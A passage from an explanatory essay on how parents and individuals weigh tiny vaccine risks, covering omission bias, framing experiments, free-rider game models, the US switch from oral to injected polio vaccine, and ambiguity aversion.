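4. When options differ only in the chance of a bad outcome, the one with the lower chance is better for the child.

If all four are true, the parent should vaccinate. The fourth is hard to deny, and it assumes less than the full expected-harm rule because it compares only the chances of a single harm. The second is also secure here because the epidemic is about to arrive, so D'Alembert's complaint about exchanging an immediate danger for a distant benefit barely applies. Real parents may doubt the third because they are unsure of the figures or distrust the people who supply them, but the 1990 question stipulated the numbers. Someone who accepts those numbers and still refuses must therefore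 reject the first premise, perhaps because they believe morality limits what a parent may do to a child even for the child's good.

### Doing harm and allowing it

Many philosophers think that harming someone is harder to justify than failing to prevent an equal harm. In 1967 Philippa Foot observed that a doctor may use a scarce drug to save five patients instead of one who needs the whole supply, but may not kill a person and use the body to save five others. One person dies and five live in both cases, but the doctor allows the first death and causes the second.

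James Rachels argued in 1975 that the distinction between killing and letting die has no moral weight in itself. He imagined a man who drowns his young cousin for an inheritance, and another who plans the same crime but finds the boy already drowning and watches him die. Rachels thought the two men equally bad. Defenders of the distinction reply that it may make no difference in this case and still matter in others.

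Even if Foot was right, the doctor in her example kills one person to benefit others. In the flu question, the vaccine protects the same child it puts at risk. Similarly, a surgeon who recommends an operation with a 6 in 10,000 risk of death, for a condition with a 10 in 10,000 risk, does not sacrifice the patient for anyone else. People still seem to distinguish between harm from acting and harm from not acting in such cases. In another 1991 experiment that Baron and Ritov describe, subjects considered a patient at risk of brain damage and rated treating as a worse decision than not treating when both led to the same 20% risk.

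A child killed by the vaccine would probably have survived without it, since 9,990 in 10,000 unvaccinated children live. If a million children get the vaccine, it will kill 600 and prevent 1,000 deaths from flu, and the children it kills will mostly not be the ones it saves. With hindsight, it can look as though some died for the sake of others. This may be why people became less reluctant to vaccinate when Ritov and Baron told them that the same children would die either way.

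The philosopher Johann Frick examined this problem in 2015 with a thought experiment about a virus that threatens a million children. One vaccine would save them all but leave each with a paralysed leg. Another would give each child a 999 in 1,000 chance of full protection, but no protection to the rest, who would die. Frick argued that officials may choose the second because they can justify it to every child by pointing to that child's prospects beforehand. Critics answer that about 1,000 children will die, and that their deaths matter more than a paralysed leg, whatever the risks were in advance. Frick's children die of the virus, not the vaccine, so his case does not settle whether doing harm is worse than allowing it. But it suggests why hindsight is a poor guide for a parent with one child, since nobody can identify beforehand a child who would be better off without the injection.

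The distinction has more force when a vaccine mainly protects other people. At the infection rate of March 2021, the number of clots AstraZeneca's vaccine caused among people in their twenties was higher than the number of intensive care admissions it prevented. An adult could still choose to have it to protect older relatives. A parent who accepted a similar balance for a child would be exposing the child to harm for the benefit of others, which is close to what Foot's principle forbids.

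### A parent's responsibility

The moral difference between causing harm and allowing it is smaller for parents than for other people, because parents must protect their children as well as avoid harming them. Many countries do not punish a stranger who fails to rescue a drowning child, but a parent who stands and watches has plainly failed in a duty. Parental responsibility therefore supports comparing death rates, although a parent might say that strangers can do this but a mother or father must never be the one who causes the death.

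*When taking action means accepting responsibility* (2021) found that parents with a stronger omission bias gave vaccination a lower priority and trusted medical providers less. They expected to be more to blame for a child's side effect and less to blame for a preventable disease, and this difference accounted for the association. The association also appeared among parents who considered vaccination important.

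Guilt can be a fitting response even when a person has done nothing wrong. The philosopher Bernard Williams gave the example of a lorry driver who, through no fault of his own, runs over a child and feels something that a bystander would not. A parent whose child died from a vaccine would probably feel the same, and a parent deciding whether to vaccinate might count that possible guilt as a reason to refuse. If the risk of death is 6 in 10,000 from the vaccine and 10 in 10,000 from flu without it, refusing lowers the expected guilt only if guilt over a vaccine death would be more than 1.67 times (10/6) as bad as guilt over a flu death. Even then, the parent would be accepting an extra 4 in 10,000 chance of the child's death to spare their own feelings.

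The regret a parent should expect also depends on how the parent decides. Reb and Connolly (2007), in *The Effects of Action, Normality, and Decision Carefulness on Anticipated Regret*, asked students to imagine being a mother whose child became ill after she had decided about a vaccine. The students expected more regret after a careless decision than after a careful one. According to Connolly and Reb, once people knew how carefully the mother had decided, whether she had vaccinated the child no longer affected how much regret they expected.

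## How fear and wording change the perceived size of a risk

Participants in the omission-bias experiments read exact death rates. Outside the laboratory, parents more often learn about a side effect from a word in a leaflet or a story on the news, and both can change how large the risk seems. Fear can also make people ignore the size of a risk entirely.

### Probability neglect and overweighting

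Someone who overweights a small probability still reacts when it changes. Under the expected-harm rule, raising a risk from 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 makes it count ten times as much. Under the 1992 weighting formula for losses, it counts 4.9 times as much. In probability neglect, the tenfold change makes almost no difference, because the person reacts only to how bad the outcome would be. A single refusal of a 1 in 100,000 risk could reflect either overweighting or probability neglect, so experimenters have to vary the probability and see whether the response changes.

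The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2002), in *Probability Neglect*, asked about a hundred law students how much they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. Each student saw one of two probabilities and one of two descriptions, the more vivid of which called the cancer gruesome and intensely painful. The median payments, with means in brackets, were:

| Description | Risk of 1 in 1,000,000 | Risk of 1 in 100,000 |
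|---|---|---|
| Plain | $25 ($71) | $100 ($194) |
| Vivid | $100 ($133) | $100 ($241) |

The median amount rose fourfold with the plain description, close to what the weighting formula predicts. It did not rise with the vivid description, although the mean rose by about 80%. Each group had only about 25 students, who chose from seven fixed amounts, so either median result could easily be due to chance.

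A better-known experiment comes from *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (2001), by the psychologists Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee. They asked people to imagine a study that might give them a painful but harmless electric shock, or might cost them $20. According to Sunstein, the median participant would pay $7 to avoid a 1% chance of the shock and $10 to avoid a 99% chance. To avoid the same chances of losing $20, the median participant would pay $1 and $18. That 18-fold rise is roughly what ordinary overweighting of small probabilities produces; Tversky and Kahneman's students showed a 27-fold rise for a $400 loss. The rise from $7 to $10 is much closer to neglect of probability. Rottenstreich and Hsee, however, proposed that people still weight the probabilities of emotional outcomes, but with a more sharply curved function.

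Part of their evidence did not replicate. In another of their experiments, 70% of participants preferred a kiss from a favourite film star to $50 when either prize had a 1% chance, but only 35% did when the prize was certain. That experiment had 40 participants. Klein and colleagues (2018) repeated it with 7,218 in *Many Labs 2* and found a small difference in the opposite direction, with 47% preferring the kiss at a 1% chance and 51% when it was certain. They did not repeat the shock experiment, and FORRT's database of replications lists no other attempt in its entry on *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*.

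### Choices between drugs

Later experiments used drug side effects, which are closer to vaccination. Pachur, Hertwig and Wolkewitz (2014), in *The Affect Gap in Risky Choice*, first asked 40 students in Basel how much they would pay to avoid each of 12 side effects, from fatigue to memory loss. The students then chose between pairs of drugs, and separately between pairs of money losses that matched their own valuations. Suppose a student would pay 20 francs to avoid fever and 25 to avoid insomnia. One drug has a 15% chance of causing fever, and the other a 10% chance of causing insomnia:

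fever drug: 0.15 × 20 = 3 francs of expected loss

insomnia drug: 0.10 × 25 = 2.50 francs of expected loss

A student who multiplies in this way takes the insomnia drug. A student who follows the minimax rule compares only the drugs' worst outcomes and takes the fever drug because fever is milder, even if the chance of fever is 90%.

The students' choices between drugs differed from their choices between the matching money losses 46% of the time. In a further study with 96 students, minimax best described how 76% of them chose between drugs, but how only 21% chose between money losses. Yet few ignored the probabilities completely. The students had to click on boxes to see the numbers, and they looked at a probability an average of four times per choice between drugs, compared with five and a half times for money.

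In that analysis, the only alternative to minimax was plain multiplication, so some of the students classed as ignoring probabilities may have been distorting them instead. Suter, Pachur and Hertwig (2015), in *How Affect Shapes Risky Choice*, therefore compared minimax with prospect theory, using 44 choices of each kind per student. For the 42 students who saw the side effects without any money values beside them, the best-fitting descriptions were:

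| | Money losses | Drug side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Prospect theory | 95% | 29% |
| Minimax | 0% | 31% |
| Neither | 5% | 40% |

Neglect seems to describe a substantial minority, and neither theory explains the largest group. The choices were hypothetical, and the smallest probabilities were around 3 in 1,000, about 300 times as high as 1 in 100,000.

People may overlook large differences between probabilities as small as those typical of vaccine harms, even when they feel no fear. Sunstein describes a study by Howard Kunreuther and colleagues in which people would pay about the same insurance premium against risks of 1 in 100,000, 1 in a million and 1 in 10 million. Each person saw only one of these figures and, with nothing to compare it with, understood it only as "small". Seeing the figures together helps less than one might expect. In another study, people would pay only 20% more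 to reduce the risk of serious injury by three times as much.

Probability neglect can lead people to accept a vaccine as well as to refuse one. Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2010), in *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities*, argue that frightened people exaggerate the benefits of preventive measures. A parent terrified of meningitis may therefore accept a vaccine against it without asking how rare the disease is. Refusal is more likely when the side effect frightens the parent more than the disease does, or is the only harm the parent pictures.

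### What makes a risk dreaded

In the late 1970s the psychologists Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein began asking people to rate dozens of hazards, from bicycles to nuclear power. Two groups of characteristics explained most of the differences between their ratings of these hazards. People dread a hazard when they cannot control it, when it kills instead of injuring, when it could kill many at once, and when those who bear the risk did not choose it or do not benefit. They also worry about hazards that are new, invisible or slow to show their effects. The more people dreaded a hazard, the riskier they judged it and the more strictly they wanted the government to regulate it. Experts' judgements followed the number of deaths more closely than the public's did.

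In rankings of 30 hazards that Slovic published in 1987, members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, rated nuclear power the riskiest and vaccinations the least risky. Experts ranked nuclear power 20th. People who are comfortable with vaccines in general may still dread a particular complication. A brain clot caused by a vaccine in a healthy young adult is often fatal and beyond the patient's control, and in early 2021 this complication was new even to doctors.

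*Risk as Feelings* (Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues, 2001) argues that people's emotional reactions to a risk often differ from their considered judgement of it. Fear seems to respond weakly to probability. Pachur and colleagues cite a 1975 experiment in which people waiting for an electric shock had much the same heart rate whether the chance of a shock was 50% or 100%. So a parent can believe that a side effect is extremely unlikely and still fear it.

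### Single stories and missing denominators

In 2011 Cornelia Betsch and colleagues showed people a mock online message board with ten accounts of vaccination, along with statistics on side effects. Raising the number of accounts that described a side effect from two to four changed people's judgement of the risk more than raising the stated rate from 20% to 40%. Emotional accounts had more influence than neutral ones.

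People misjudge risks partly because they estimate how common something is by how easily they can think of examples, a habit Tversky and Kahneman called the availability heuristic. Vaccine injuries provide examples, but prevented illnesses don't, because nobody can identify a particular child who would have caught measles without the vaccine. A story can also focus attention on the one case in which a precaution did harm. Sunstein quotes an interview with a young person about a woman who drowned because her seat belt trapped her in a sinking car. The interviewee agreed that people should wear seat belts in case of an accident, but when reminded of the woman, answered, "I don't think you should, in that case." But people can't know beforehand which accident they will have, just as parents can't know which child a vaccine will harm.

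A news story about a vaccine injury shows that the harm can happen, if the vaccine caused the injury, but it is hardly any evidence of how often. Suppose 10 million people are vaccinated. At a risk of 1 in 10,000, about 1,000 of them will be injured, and at 1 in a million, about ten will be. A journalist could find a case to report either way. A viewer who knows 300 vaccinated people and adds that case to them may feel that the risk is about 1 in 300. If the true risk is 1 in 100,000, that impression is more than 300 times too high.

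A count of cases also misleads when it is given without the number of doses. In the spring of 2021, 79 cases of dangerous clots sounded alarming to anyone who had not also heard that Britain had given 20.2 million doses. A very safe vaccine can harm more people than a dangerous one if far more people receive it. Even when people see the denominator, they may not use it. In 1997 Kimihiko Yamagishi found that students rated a cancer that kills 1,286 out of 10,000 people as riskier than one that kills 24.14 out of 100, although the second is nearly twice as deadly.

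### How people read "rare" and "very rare"

Few patients know what regulators mean by "rare" and "very rare". In 2002 Dianne Berry, Peter Knapp and Theo Raynor reported that members of the public, on average, took "rare" to mean 8% and "very rare" to mean 4%. Officially, "rare" means no more than 0.1% and "very rare" means less than 0.01%. A few high guesses probably inflated both averages, but a typical reader of "very rare" still seems to imagine a risk hundreds of times higher than the true one.

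In *Excluding numeric side-effect information produces lower vaccine intentions*, Shoots-Reinhard, Lawrence and colleagues (2022) tested whether numbers help people judge the risk of side effects. They told 595 American adults about an imaginary vaccine with the side effects of Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine and a very rare clotting disorder. Some participants saw only a list of side effects, as patients in the United States usually do. Others saw the list with the frequency words used in Europe, with percentages, or with both. Everyone then estimated how often three of the side effects occurred. Participants who had not seen percentages overestimated an average of 2.5 of the three, compared with 1.0 for those who had. Overestimates were most common among people who had seen the frequency words without percentages.

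The measure was crude because it counted both someone who put the clotting risk at 1% and someone who put it at 50% as having overestimated it. But seeing percentages also affected people's intentions. After adjusting for age, education, politics and other differences, the researchers estimated that 70% of those who saw percentages were at least moderately likely to have the vaccine, compared with 54% of those who did not. Describing the risk in words alone made no clear difference.

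Among the 217 participants who had earlier said they were hesitant about recommended vaccines, the figures were 43% with both words and percentages and 24% with the plain list. This result comes from an exploratory analysis of groups of roughly 50 people, so it needs to be replicated. If it is right, it is evidence against Sunstein's suggestion that a government trying to calm fear of a tiny risk may do better to change the subject than to stress how unlikely the harm is.

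### The framing trial

The largest experiment on wording is a randomised trial with 8,998 participants, about half American and half British, most of whom took part in the summer of 2021. Sudharsanan, Favaretti and colleagues, in *Effects of side-effect risk framing strategies on COVID-19 vaccine intentions*, described a hypothetical new vaccine that could cause serious blood clots, about as often as the vaccines then in use. Everyone saw the risk as a number. Chance decided whether they also saw the words "very low risk" beside it, and whether they saw a comparison with deaths on the road, with deaths from COVID-19 or with nothing. About 65% of people who saw no addition of a given kind said they would have the vaccine. The additions changed that share as follows:

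| Addition or change | Effect in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| "Very low risk" | +3.0 | 1.0 to 4.9 |
| Comparison with road deaths | +2.4 | 0.0 to 4.7 |
| Comparison with COVID-19 deaths | +0.8 | −1.6 to 3.2 |
| Relative instead of absolute comparison | +1.3 | −1.1 to 3.6 |
| "Very low risk" and road deaths together | +6.1 | 2.8 to 9.5 |

The effect of the comparison with road deaths is only just distinguishable from chance, and the team had not planned in advance to analyze the combination. They were surprised that the comparison with COVID-19 deaths made so little difference, since the disease killed 170 of every 100,000 Americans in 2020 and motor vehicles killed 12. They suggest that people had a better sense of the danger of driving than of COVID-19. But the difference between the two effects, 2.4 and 0.8 points, could also be due to chance, so the trial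 does not establish that one comparison works better than the other.

Sudharsanan and colleagues found no evidence that the effects differed between the two countries, although they could have missed a small difference. They had thought Americans might respond less because vaccines had become political in the United States. Their participants were mostly young (69% of the Americans were 30 or under), and many had probably been vaccinated already. The team asked them to answer as if they were unvaccinated.

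Unlike "very rare", the phrase "very low risk" is a judgement about the number beside it and adds no fact. It may help readers who don't know whether 1 in 100,000 is a lot, but it also leaves less of the judgement to them.

### Fact boxes

A fact box is a short table that shows what happens to people with and without a treatment. In *How Communicating Vaccine Benefits and Harms in Fact Boxes Affects Risk Perceptions*, Felgendreff, Renkewitz and Betsch (2023) invented a disease and a vaccine so they could vary the benefits and harms separately. The main results cover only people who passed a test of their understanding of the box.

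In the first experiment, with 430 people, doubling the rates of mild side effects (fever, for example, from 16.8% to 33.6%) barely raised the perceived risk of vaccination and had no detectable effect on intention to vaccinate. In the second, with 541 people, doubling the rates lowered intention slightly, but the effect disappeared when the researchers included people who failed the test. The vaccine's effectiveness mattered far more. People also judged a more effective vaccine to be less risky, although its side effects were the same. That is an error if they were thinking only of side effects, but not if they were counting the chance of catching the disease despite the vaccine.

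A careful reader had good grounds to refuse a vaccine that doubled fevers, even though the disease can cause meningitis. In the box, 48% of unvaccinated people would be infected and 2.4% would get meningitis, but these figures applied only to people exposed to the virus. The accompanying text put the disease at 1 case per 100,000 people a year. Among 100,000 people, even a perfect vaccine would therefore prevent about one case a year, while causing nearly 13,000 more fevers than a placebo. Fact boxes for real vaccines also give risks for people already exposed, so their readers need to know how likely exposure is.

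### Belief, intention and vaccination

A message can correct people's beliefs about a vaccine without changing whether they intend to get it, and even a change in intention may not affect what they do. In 2014, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues reported an experiment in which they showed some of 1,759 American parents evidence that the MMR vaccine does not cause autism. Fewer of the parents who read it believed that the vaccine causes autism, but they were no more willing to vaccinate a future child. Among the parents most hostile to vaccines, the share who were likely to vaccinate fell from 70% to 45%. That drop may not be typical, because Kathryn Haglin found no such backfire when she repeated a similar experiment on flu vaccine in 2017.

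In a trial by Hengchen Dai and colleagues in California, text-message reminders raised COVID-19 vaccination by 3.6 percentage points, presumably among people who already meant to get vaccinated. Adding a video designed to overcome hesitancy did not raise it further.

Neither Sudharsanan and colleagues nor Shoots-Reinhard and colleagues measured whether people got vaccinated. Sudharsanan and colleagues cite two studies in which people who intended to have a COVID-19 vaccine usually did so. But someone whose answer changes after reading three extra words may hold the new intention less firmly than someone who formed it unprompted. In the Swedish trial of guaranteed payments, messages about health had no detectable effect on vaccination. A rise of three points in intention could therefore mean a much smaller rise in vaccinations.

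Which outcome matters depends on the aim. A health service trying to stop an epidemic needs people to get vaccinated, but a doctor explaining a vaccine has succeeded if the patient understands the risks, even if the patient then declines. By the doctor's standard, the percentages in the American experiment were an improvement whether or not they would have led anyone to get vaccinated.

### Comparisons with everyday risks

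Comparing a side effect with a familiar danger can help people judge the size of the risk, provided both risks are of the same outcome. The framing trial compared clots, which are not always fatal, with road deaths. Comparing deaths from clots with road deaths would be a closer match. If a vaccine causes clots in 1 in 100,000 people and a quarter of them die, the risk of death is 0.25 per 100,000, about the same as an average American's risk of dying in a week of road traffic. In Britain, where road deaths are much rarer, it is about the same as the risk from six weeks of road traffic.

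People can choose an accurate comparison for its effect. Lightning kills fewer than one American in 10 million a year, so an opponent of the vaccine could say, just as truthfully, that the vaccine is roughly 30 times as likely to kill someone as lightning is in a year. Readers who see only one comparison learn something about the size of the risk, but the view of whoever chose it also influences them. Giving both comparisons, or a scale showing several dangers, reduces this influence.

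The useful comparison when deciding whether to have the vaccine is between its risk and the harm it prevents in people of the same age, as in the Winton Centre's charts. At the infection rate of March 2021, the benefits of AstraZeneca's vaccine in those charts clearly outweighed the risks for people in their sixties but not for people in their twenties. A comparison with road deaths would have looked reassuring to both groups. Comparisons with driving or lightning do not help with the decision. People accept the danger of driving because they need to get somewhere, and accepting it does not commit them to any other risk of the same size.

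## When refusing a tiny risk can be reasonable

A person can know a vaccine's risk exactly, feel no particular dread of it and still decline the vaccine. They might argue that other people's immunity already protects them, that nobody yet knows the true risk, that dangers this small are not worth acting on, or that a vaccination programme is unfair to the few people it harms. Each argument holds in some circumstances, but in fewer than it first appears.

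### Relying on other people's immunity

A vaccine that stops infection also protects unvaccinated people, because they meet fewer infectious people. This gives them a selfish reason to refuse it. Suppose the chance of catching the disease falls as more people become immune, while the vaccine's risk stays the same. At some level of coverage, the vaccine then becomes a greater danger to an individual than the disease. If each person should do what is safest for himself or herself, refusing is then reasonable. Economists call someone who refuses for this reason a free-rider.

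In 2004 the mathematicians Chris Bauch and David Earn worked out where that level lies. They treated vaccination as a game, in the mathematical sense that each person's best choice depends on what others choose. Tjikundi and Broom (2025), in *The Vaccination Game on Networks*, restate the model before extending it to people with different numbers of contacts. In the original version the vaccine works perfectly for life, people mix at random and everyone knows the risks. Let R₀ be the number of people whom one infected person would infect if nobody were immune, and p the vaccinated share of the population. In the long run, an unvaccinated person's lifetime chance of infection is:

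1 − 1 / [R₀ × (1 − p)]

For example, suppose R₀ is 5, the disease seriously harms 1 in 1,000 of the people it infects, and the vaccine seriously harms 1 in 100,000 recipients.

| Share vaccinated | Lifetime chance of infection if unvaccinated | Serious harm per 100,000 unvaccinated people | Serious harm per 100,000 vaccinated people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 80 | 1 |
| 50% | 60% | 60 | 1 |
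| 70% | 33% | 33 | 1 |
| 79% | 4.8% | 4.8 | 1 |
| 79.8% | 1% | 1 | 1 |
| 80% | 0% | 0 | 1 |

If r is the vaccine's risk divided by the risk from one infection (here 0.01), the two dangers are equal when coverage is:

1 − 1 / [R₀ × (1 − r)] = 79.8%

Below this level of coverage people gain by getting vaccinated, and above it they lose, so coverage should settle there. The disease dies out only at 80% coverage, so people acting purely in their own interest never quite eliminate it.

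With a vaccine this safe, free-riding is safer than vaccination only when coverage is above the level needed for elimination or less than a fifth of a percentage point below it. At 70% coverage, refusing is still 33 times as dangerous as accepting. False beliefs can do far more damage than selfishness. If people think the vaccine is 50 times as dangerous as it is, r rises to 0.5 and coverage settles at 60%, where the true risk of refusing is 50 per 100,000.

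The free-rider also puts other people in danger. In this model, as long as coverage is below 80%, each extra vaccination prevents one infection on average. At 79.8%, a person who refuses swaps a 1 in 100,000 risk from the vaccine for an equal risk from the disease, and adds about 99 in 100,000 to the combined risks of everyone else. The argument is therefore consistent only for someone who gives other people's health almost no weight. Other people do not see the choice as neutral either. *Vaccination as a social contract* (Korn, Böhm and colleagues, 2020) reports four experiments in which vaccinated people were less generous towards people who had not had a vaccine.

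If coverage is securely above the threshold, one more refusal harms nobody in the model and spares the refuser a small risk. But a parent cannot be sure that coverage will stay that high throughout a child's life. Bauch, Bhattacharyya and Ball (2010), in *Rapid Emergence of Free-Riding Behavior in New Pediatric Immunization Programs*, simulated a new vaccine against a disease that spreads like measles. In the first years, nearly all parents had good reason to accept the vaccine, but self-interest began to favour refusal within two to five years. When one year's parents relied on the immunity of older children and later parents did the same, outbreaks could return while the first group's children were still young enough to become seriously ill.

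The gap between selfish choices and the common good can be much wider for other diseases. In *Group interest versus self-interest in smallpox vaccination policy*, Bauch, Galvani and Earn (2003) considered whether Americans should be vaccinated against smallpox in case of a terrorist attack. They assumed that the vaccine kills one person in a million, that smallpox kills 30% of those it infects, and that there is a 1% chance of an attack that exposes 5,000 people. People who declined could still be vaccinated after an attack, which made waiting attractive. Self-interest would lead 19% of people to be vaccinated beforehand, but deaths would be lowest if 47% were. The shortfall would mean 54% more deaths. In 100,000 runs with other plausible assumptions, self-interest led to 22% more deaths on average.

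Nobody knew the chance of an attack, and people did not reason as the model assumed. In polls, about 60% of Americans said they would have the smallpox vaccine, a level of uptake that would be selfishly rational only if the chance of an attack were about 4.7%. Lim and Zhang (2020), in *Herd immunity and a vaccination game*, found that enough players in a laboratory game chose vaccination to reach herd immunity. Ntais and Talias (2026), in *Free Riding in Healthcare Through a Game-Theoretic Lens*, warn that such models explain little when people go unvaccinated because they distrust officials or cannot reach a clinic.

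### Polio after 1979

American parents faced a real version of the free-rider's choice with polio. In 1952 the disease paralysed more than 20,000 people in the United States. An injected vaccine made from killed virus arrived in 1955, and in the early 1960s doctors replaced it almost entirely with an oral vaccine made from weakened live virus. The oral vaccine makes the gut more resistant to infection, and recently vaccinated children pass the weakened virus on, which immunises some of the people around them. The last cases caught from wild virus within the United States occurred in 1979, according to the CDC's *Poliomyelitis Prevention in the United States* (2000).

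The weakened virus in oral polio vaccine occasionally causes the paralysis the vaccine is meant to prevent. Of the 152 cases of paralytic polio in the United States between 1980 and 1998, the vaccine caused 144. Travellers brought in six, and investigators could not classify the other two. The CDC put the risk at one case per 2.4 million doses, or one per 750,000 first doses. The first-dose figure is several times the WHO estimate, partly because it includes people who caught the virus from a vaccinated child. Of the 132 people the vaccine had paralysed by 1995, 48 were healthy people who caught the virus from a vaccinated child or in the community, so they had not accepted the risk. Another 32 had immune disorders.

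In 1985, a parent could reasonably think that the oral vaccine was more dangerous to a child than wild polio, as long as other families kept using it. If every family had stopped, most children would eventually have caught polio, which paralyses between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 of the people it infects. Even a risk of 1 in 1,000 is 750 times the risk of paralysis from a first dose of the vaccine.

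Refusing all protection was still a poor choice. An unvaccinated child could catch the vaccine virus from a playmate, and wild virus could return from abroad. The last two American outbreaks, in 1972 and 1979, struck Christian Scientists and an Amish community, groups that objected to vaccination and could not rely on the high immunity of the country as a whole. A cautious parent had a good argument for choosing the injected vaccine instead, which has no known serious side effect, although it then made up a tiny share of the doses in use.

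Officials kept the oral vaccine for so long because the injected one gives less protection in the gut, and they feared that imported virus would spread among people who had received only injections. That danger shrank as other countries eliminated polio. The last wild case in the Americas occurred in Peru in 1991. In 1996 the CDC's advisers recommended two injected doses followed by two oral ones, and the policy took effect the next year. Some doctors worried that the extra injections would discourage parents, but in a study of 36,391 Oklahoma children, 80% were up to date on their vaccinations whichever vaccine they had received first. Polio cases caused by the vaccine fell to five in 1997 and two in 1998. In June 1999 the advisers voted eight to none, with one abstention, to use only the injected vaccine from January 2000.

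The switch could probably have come earlier. *Vaccine policy changes and epidemiology of poliomyelitis in the United States* (2004) reports an average of nine vaccine-caused cases a year from 1961 to 1989, so the toll was steady and well known. Sweden and Finland had relied on injected vaccine alone. Going without any vaccine remained unsafe after the switch, however. In 2022 an unvaccinated man in Rockland County, New York, became paralysed after catching a virus descended from the oral vaccine, which other countries still used.

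### Uncertain risks

The polio risk was tiny but precisely known, because doctors had given hundreds of millions of doses. Early recipients of a new vaccine have no such record to rely on. Many people dislike a risk more when its probability is uncertain, a tendency called ambiguity aversion. The economist Daniel Ellsberg described the classic case in 1961. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Most people prefer to draw from the first urn when red wins a prize, and they still prefer it when black wins, although the second urn cannot have worse odds for both colours.

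One could defend refusing a new vaccine by arguing that when nobody knows a probability, it is prudent to lean towards the worst plausible value. On this view, refusal is prudent because the vaccine's risk is uncertain and, at the worst plausible value, the vaccine would do more harm than the disease.

Courbage and Peter (2021), in *On the effect of uncertainty on personal vaccination decisions*, built a model of someone who reasons in this way. The person starts with a best estimate of the risk, q, but allows a small chance, ε, that the estimate is worthless and the true risk could be anything from zero to certainty. He or she then averages the best and worst cases, giving the worst a weight of α. For side effects, this works out as:

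risk the person acts on = (1 − ε) × q + α × ε

Suppose a person is 99.99% confident in an official risk of 1 in 100,000 (q = 1/100,000, ε = 1/10,000) and gives the worst case half the weight when the figure is in doubt (α = 1/2). That person acts as though the risk were 6 in 100,000. This is too pessimistic for most real vaccines, because the formula's worst case is a vaccine that harms everyone, and the first few thousand doses would rule that out. If the plausible range runs only from 0.5 to 4 in 100,000, weighting the two ends equally gives 2.25 in 100,000.

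Courbage and Peter prove that uncertainty about a vaccine's side effects or effectiveness always makes vaccination less attractive to people averse to ambiguity, because it affects only the option of having the vaccine. Uncertainty about the disease makes both options look worse, since a vaccinated person may still fall ill. It can make people more or less inclined to vaccinate, depending on whether they would find a side effect harder to bear when already sick. Uncertainty about how severe the illness might be usually encourages vaccination, especially when side effects are rare.

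The result about the disease comes partly from the model's unusual assumption that the vaccine lowers the chance of illness by a fixed amount, say two percentage points, however common the disease is. Most vaccines prevent a roughly fixed share of cases, so they provide more benefit when the disease is more common. If the model worked this way, doubts about how common the disease is would more often be a reason to accept the vaccine.

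There is little experimental evidence. In *Communicating Scientific Uncertainty About the COVID-19 Pandemic*, participants who read about scientific uncertainty worried more about the disease. Their intentions to get vaccinated were slightly higher than the control group's, but the overall differences between the groups were not significant. In *Intolerance of Uncertainty and Attitudes towards Vaccination Impact Vaccinal Decision*, Brun, Akinyemi and colleagues (2022) presented six scenarios to 485 people. Participants' general intolerance of uncertainty affected their decisions, but how uncertain a scenario seemed did not.

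Whether leaning towards the worst case is a mistake depends on what people know. If a risk is equally likely to be 1 in a million or 19 in a million, a person's chance of harm is 10 in a million, and someone who makes the choice once has no reason to treat it as worse than a well-measured risk of that size. A defender of caution can reply that nobody has such precise odds for a new vaccine and that early estimates are often too low. The British estimate of clots after AstraZeneca's vaccine, for example, quadrupled between April and June 2021. But early estimates of a new disease's risks can also be too low, so a cautious person who assumes the worst about the vaccine should assume the worst about the disease too.

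Waiting for better evidence can make sense even for someone with no aversion to ambiguity. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a vaccine seriously harms 1 in a million people and a 10% chance that it harms 1 in 10,000. It would spare a person a 5 in 100,000 risk from the disease this season. Studies will settle the question within a month, and a month's delay costs a tenth of the protection. The expected benefits per 100,000 people are:

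vaccinate now: 5 − 1.09 = 3.91

wait, and vaccinate only if the lower risk is confirmed: 0.9 × (4.5 − 0.1) = 3.96

Waiting is slightly better. If the delay reduced the protection by a fifth, the second figure would fall to 3.51 and waiting would be a mistake. The studies also depend on other people getting the vaccine first, so the person who waits is free-riding on the risk those people take.

### When distrust justifies a higher estimate

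People often doubt a published risk because they distrust whoever published it. Officials' reassurance is good evidence that a vaccine is safe only if they would probably have said something different about a dangerous one.

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 1% chance that a vaccine harms 1 in 1,000 people and a 99% chance that it harms 1 in 100,000. The reader's average estimate is about 2 in 100,000. An agency then announces that it has found no sign of the higher risk. If the agency would detect and disclose such a risk 95% of the time, Bayes' rule lowers the estimate to 1.05 in 100,000. If it would make the same announcement whether or not the higher risk was real, the estimate stays at about 2 in 100,000.

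In this example, the reader's estimate is therefore twice as high with complete distrust as with near-complete trust, but only because a reader who completely distrusts the agency ignores its reassurance. To go above 2, the reader would need evidence that the agency is more likely to give reassurance when a vaccine is dangerous than when it is safe. Disliking the government doesn't provide that evidence, though a history of burying bad results might.

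A specific known failure is a better reason to doubt a safety finding than general suspicion is. Anyone who knew in 2021 that masking could hide side effects from the FDA's searches was right to give less weight to the lack of a signal for myocarditis, but this was no reason to doubt the Israeli and Nordic findings, which came from other records. Suppose three agencies would each miss or conceal the higher risk half the time, for unrelated reasons. All three would fail together only one time in eight, so if all three reported no higher risk, the reader's estimate would fall to about 1.1 in 100,000.

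*'Erring on the side of rare events'* argues that governments' conflicting decisions about AstraZeneca's vaccine created ambiguity and undermined confidence. But governments could agree on the risk of clots and still decide differently if their countries had different infection rates and supplies of other vaccines. A reader who distrusts an agency's figures for side effects should usually distrust its figures for the disease too. The case for refusal is stronger if officials exaggerate the disease and weaker if they play it down to avoid panic.

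### Chances too small to count

Some philosophers have proposed ignoring very small probabilities. The French naturalist Buffon set a threshold in his 1777 essay on moral arithmetic, which Hey, Neugebauer and Pasca have translated into English. He calculated from mortality tables that a man of 56 has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying in the next 24 hours. Since a healthy man of that age does not worry about dying today, Buffon concluded that people should treat any chance of 1 in 10,000 or less as zero. He had sent the idea to Daniel Bernoulli, who replied that many of those who die on a given day are already ill, and that 1 in 100,000 would be a better limit.

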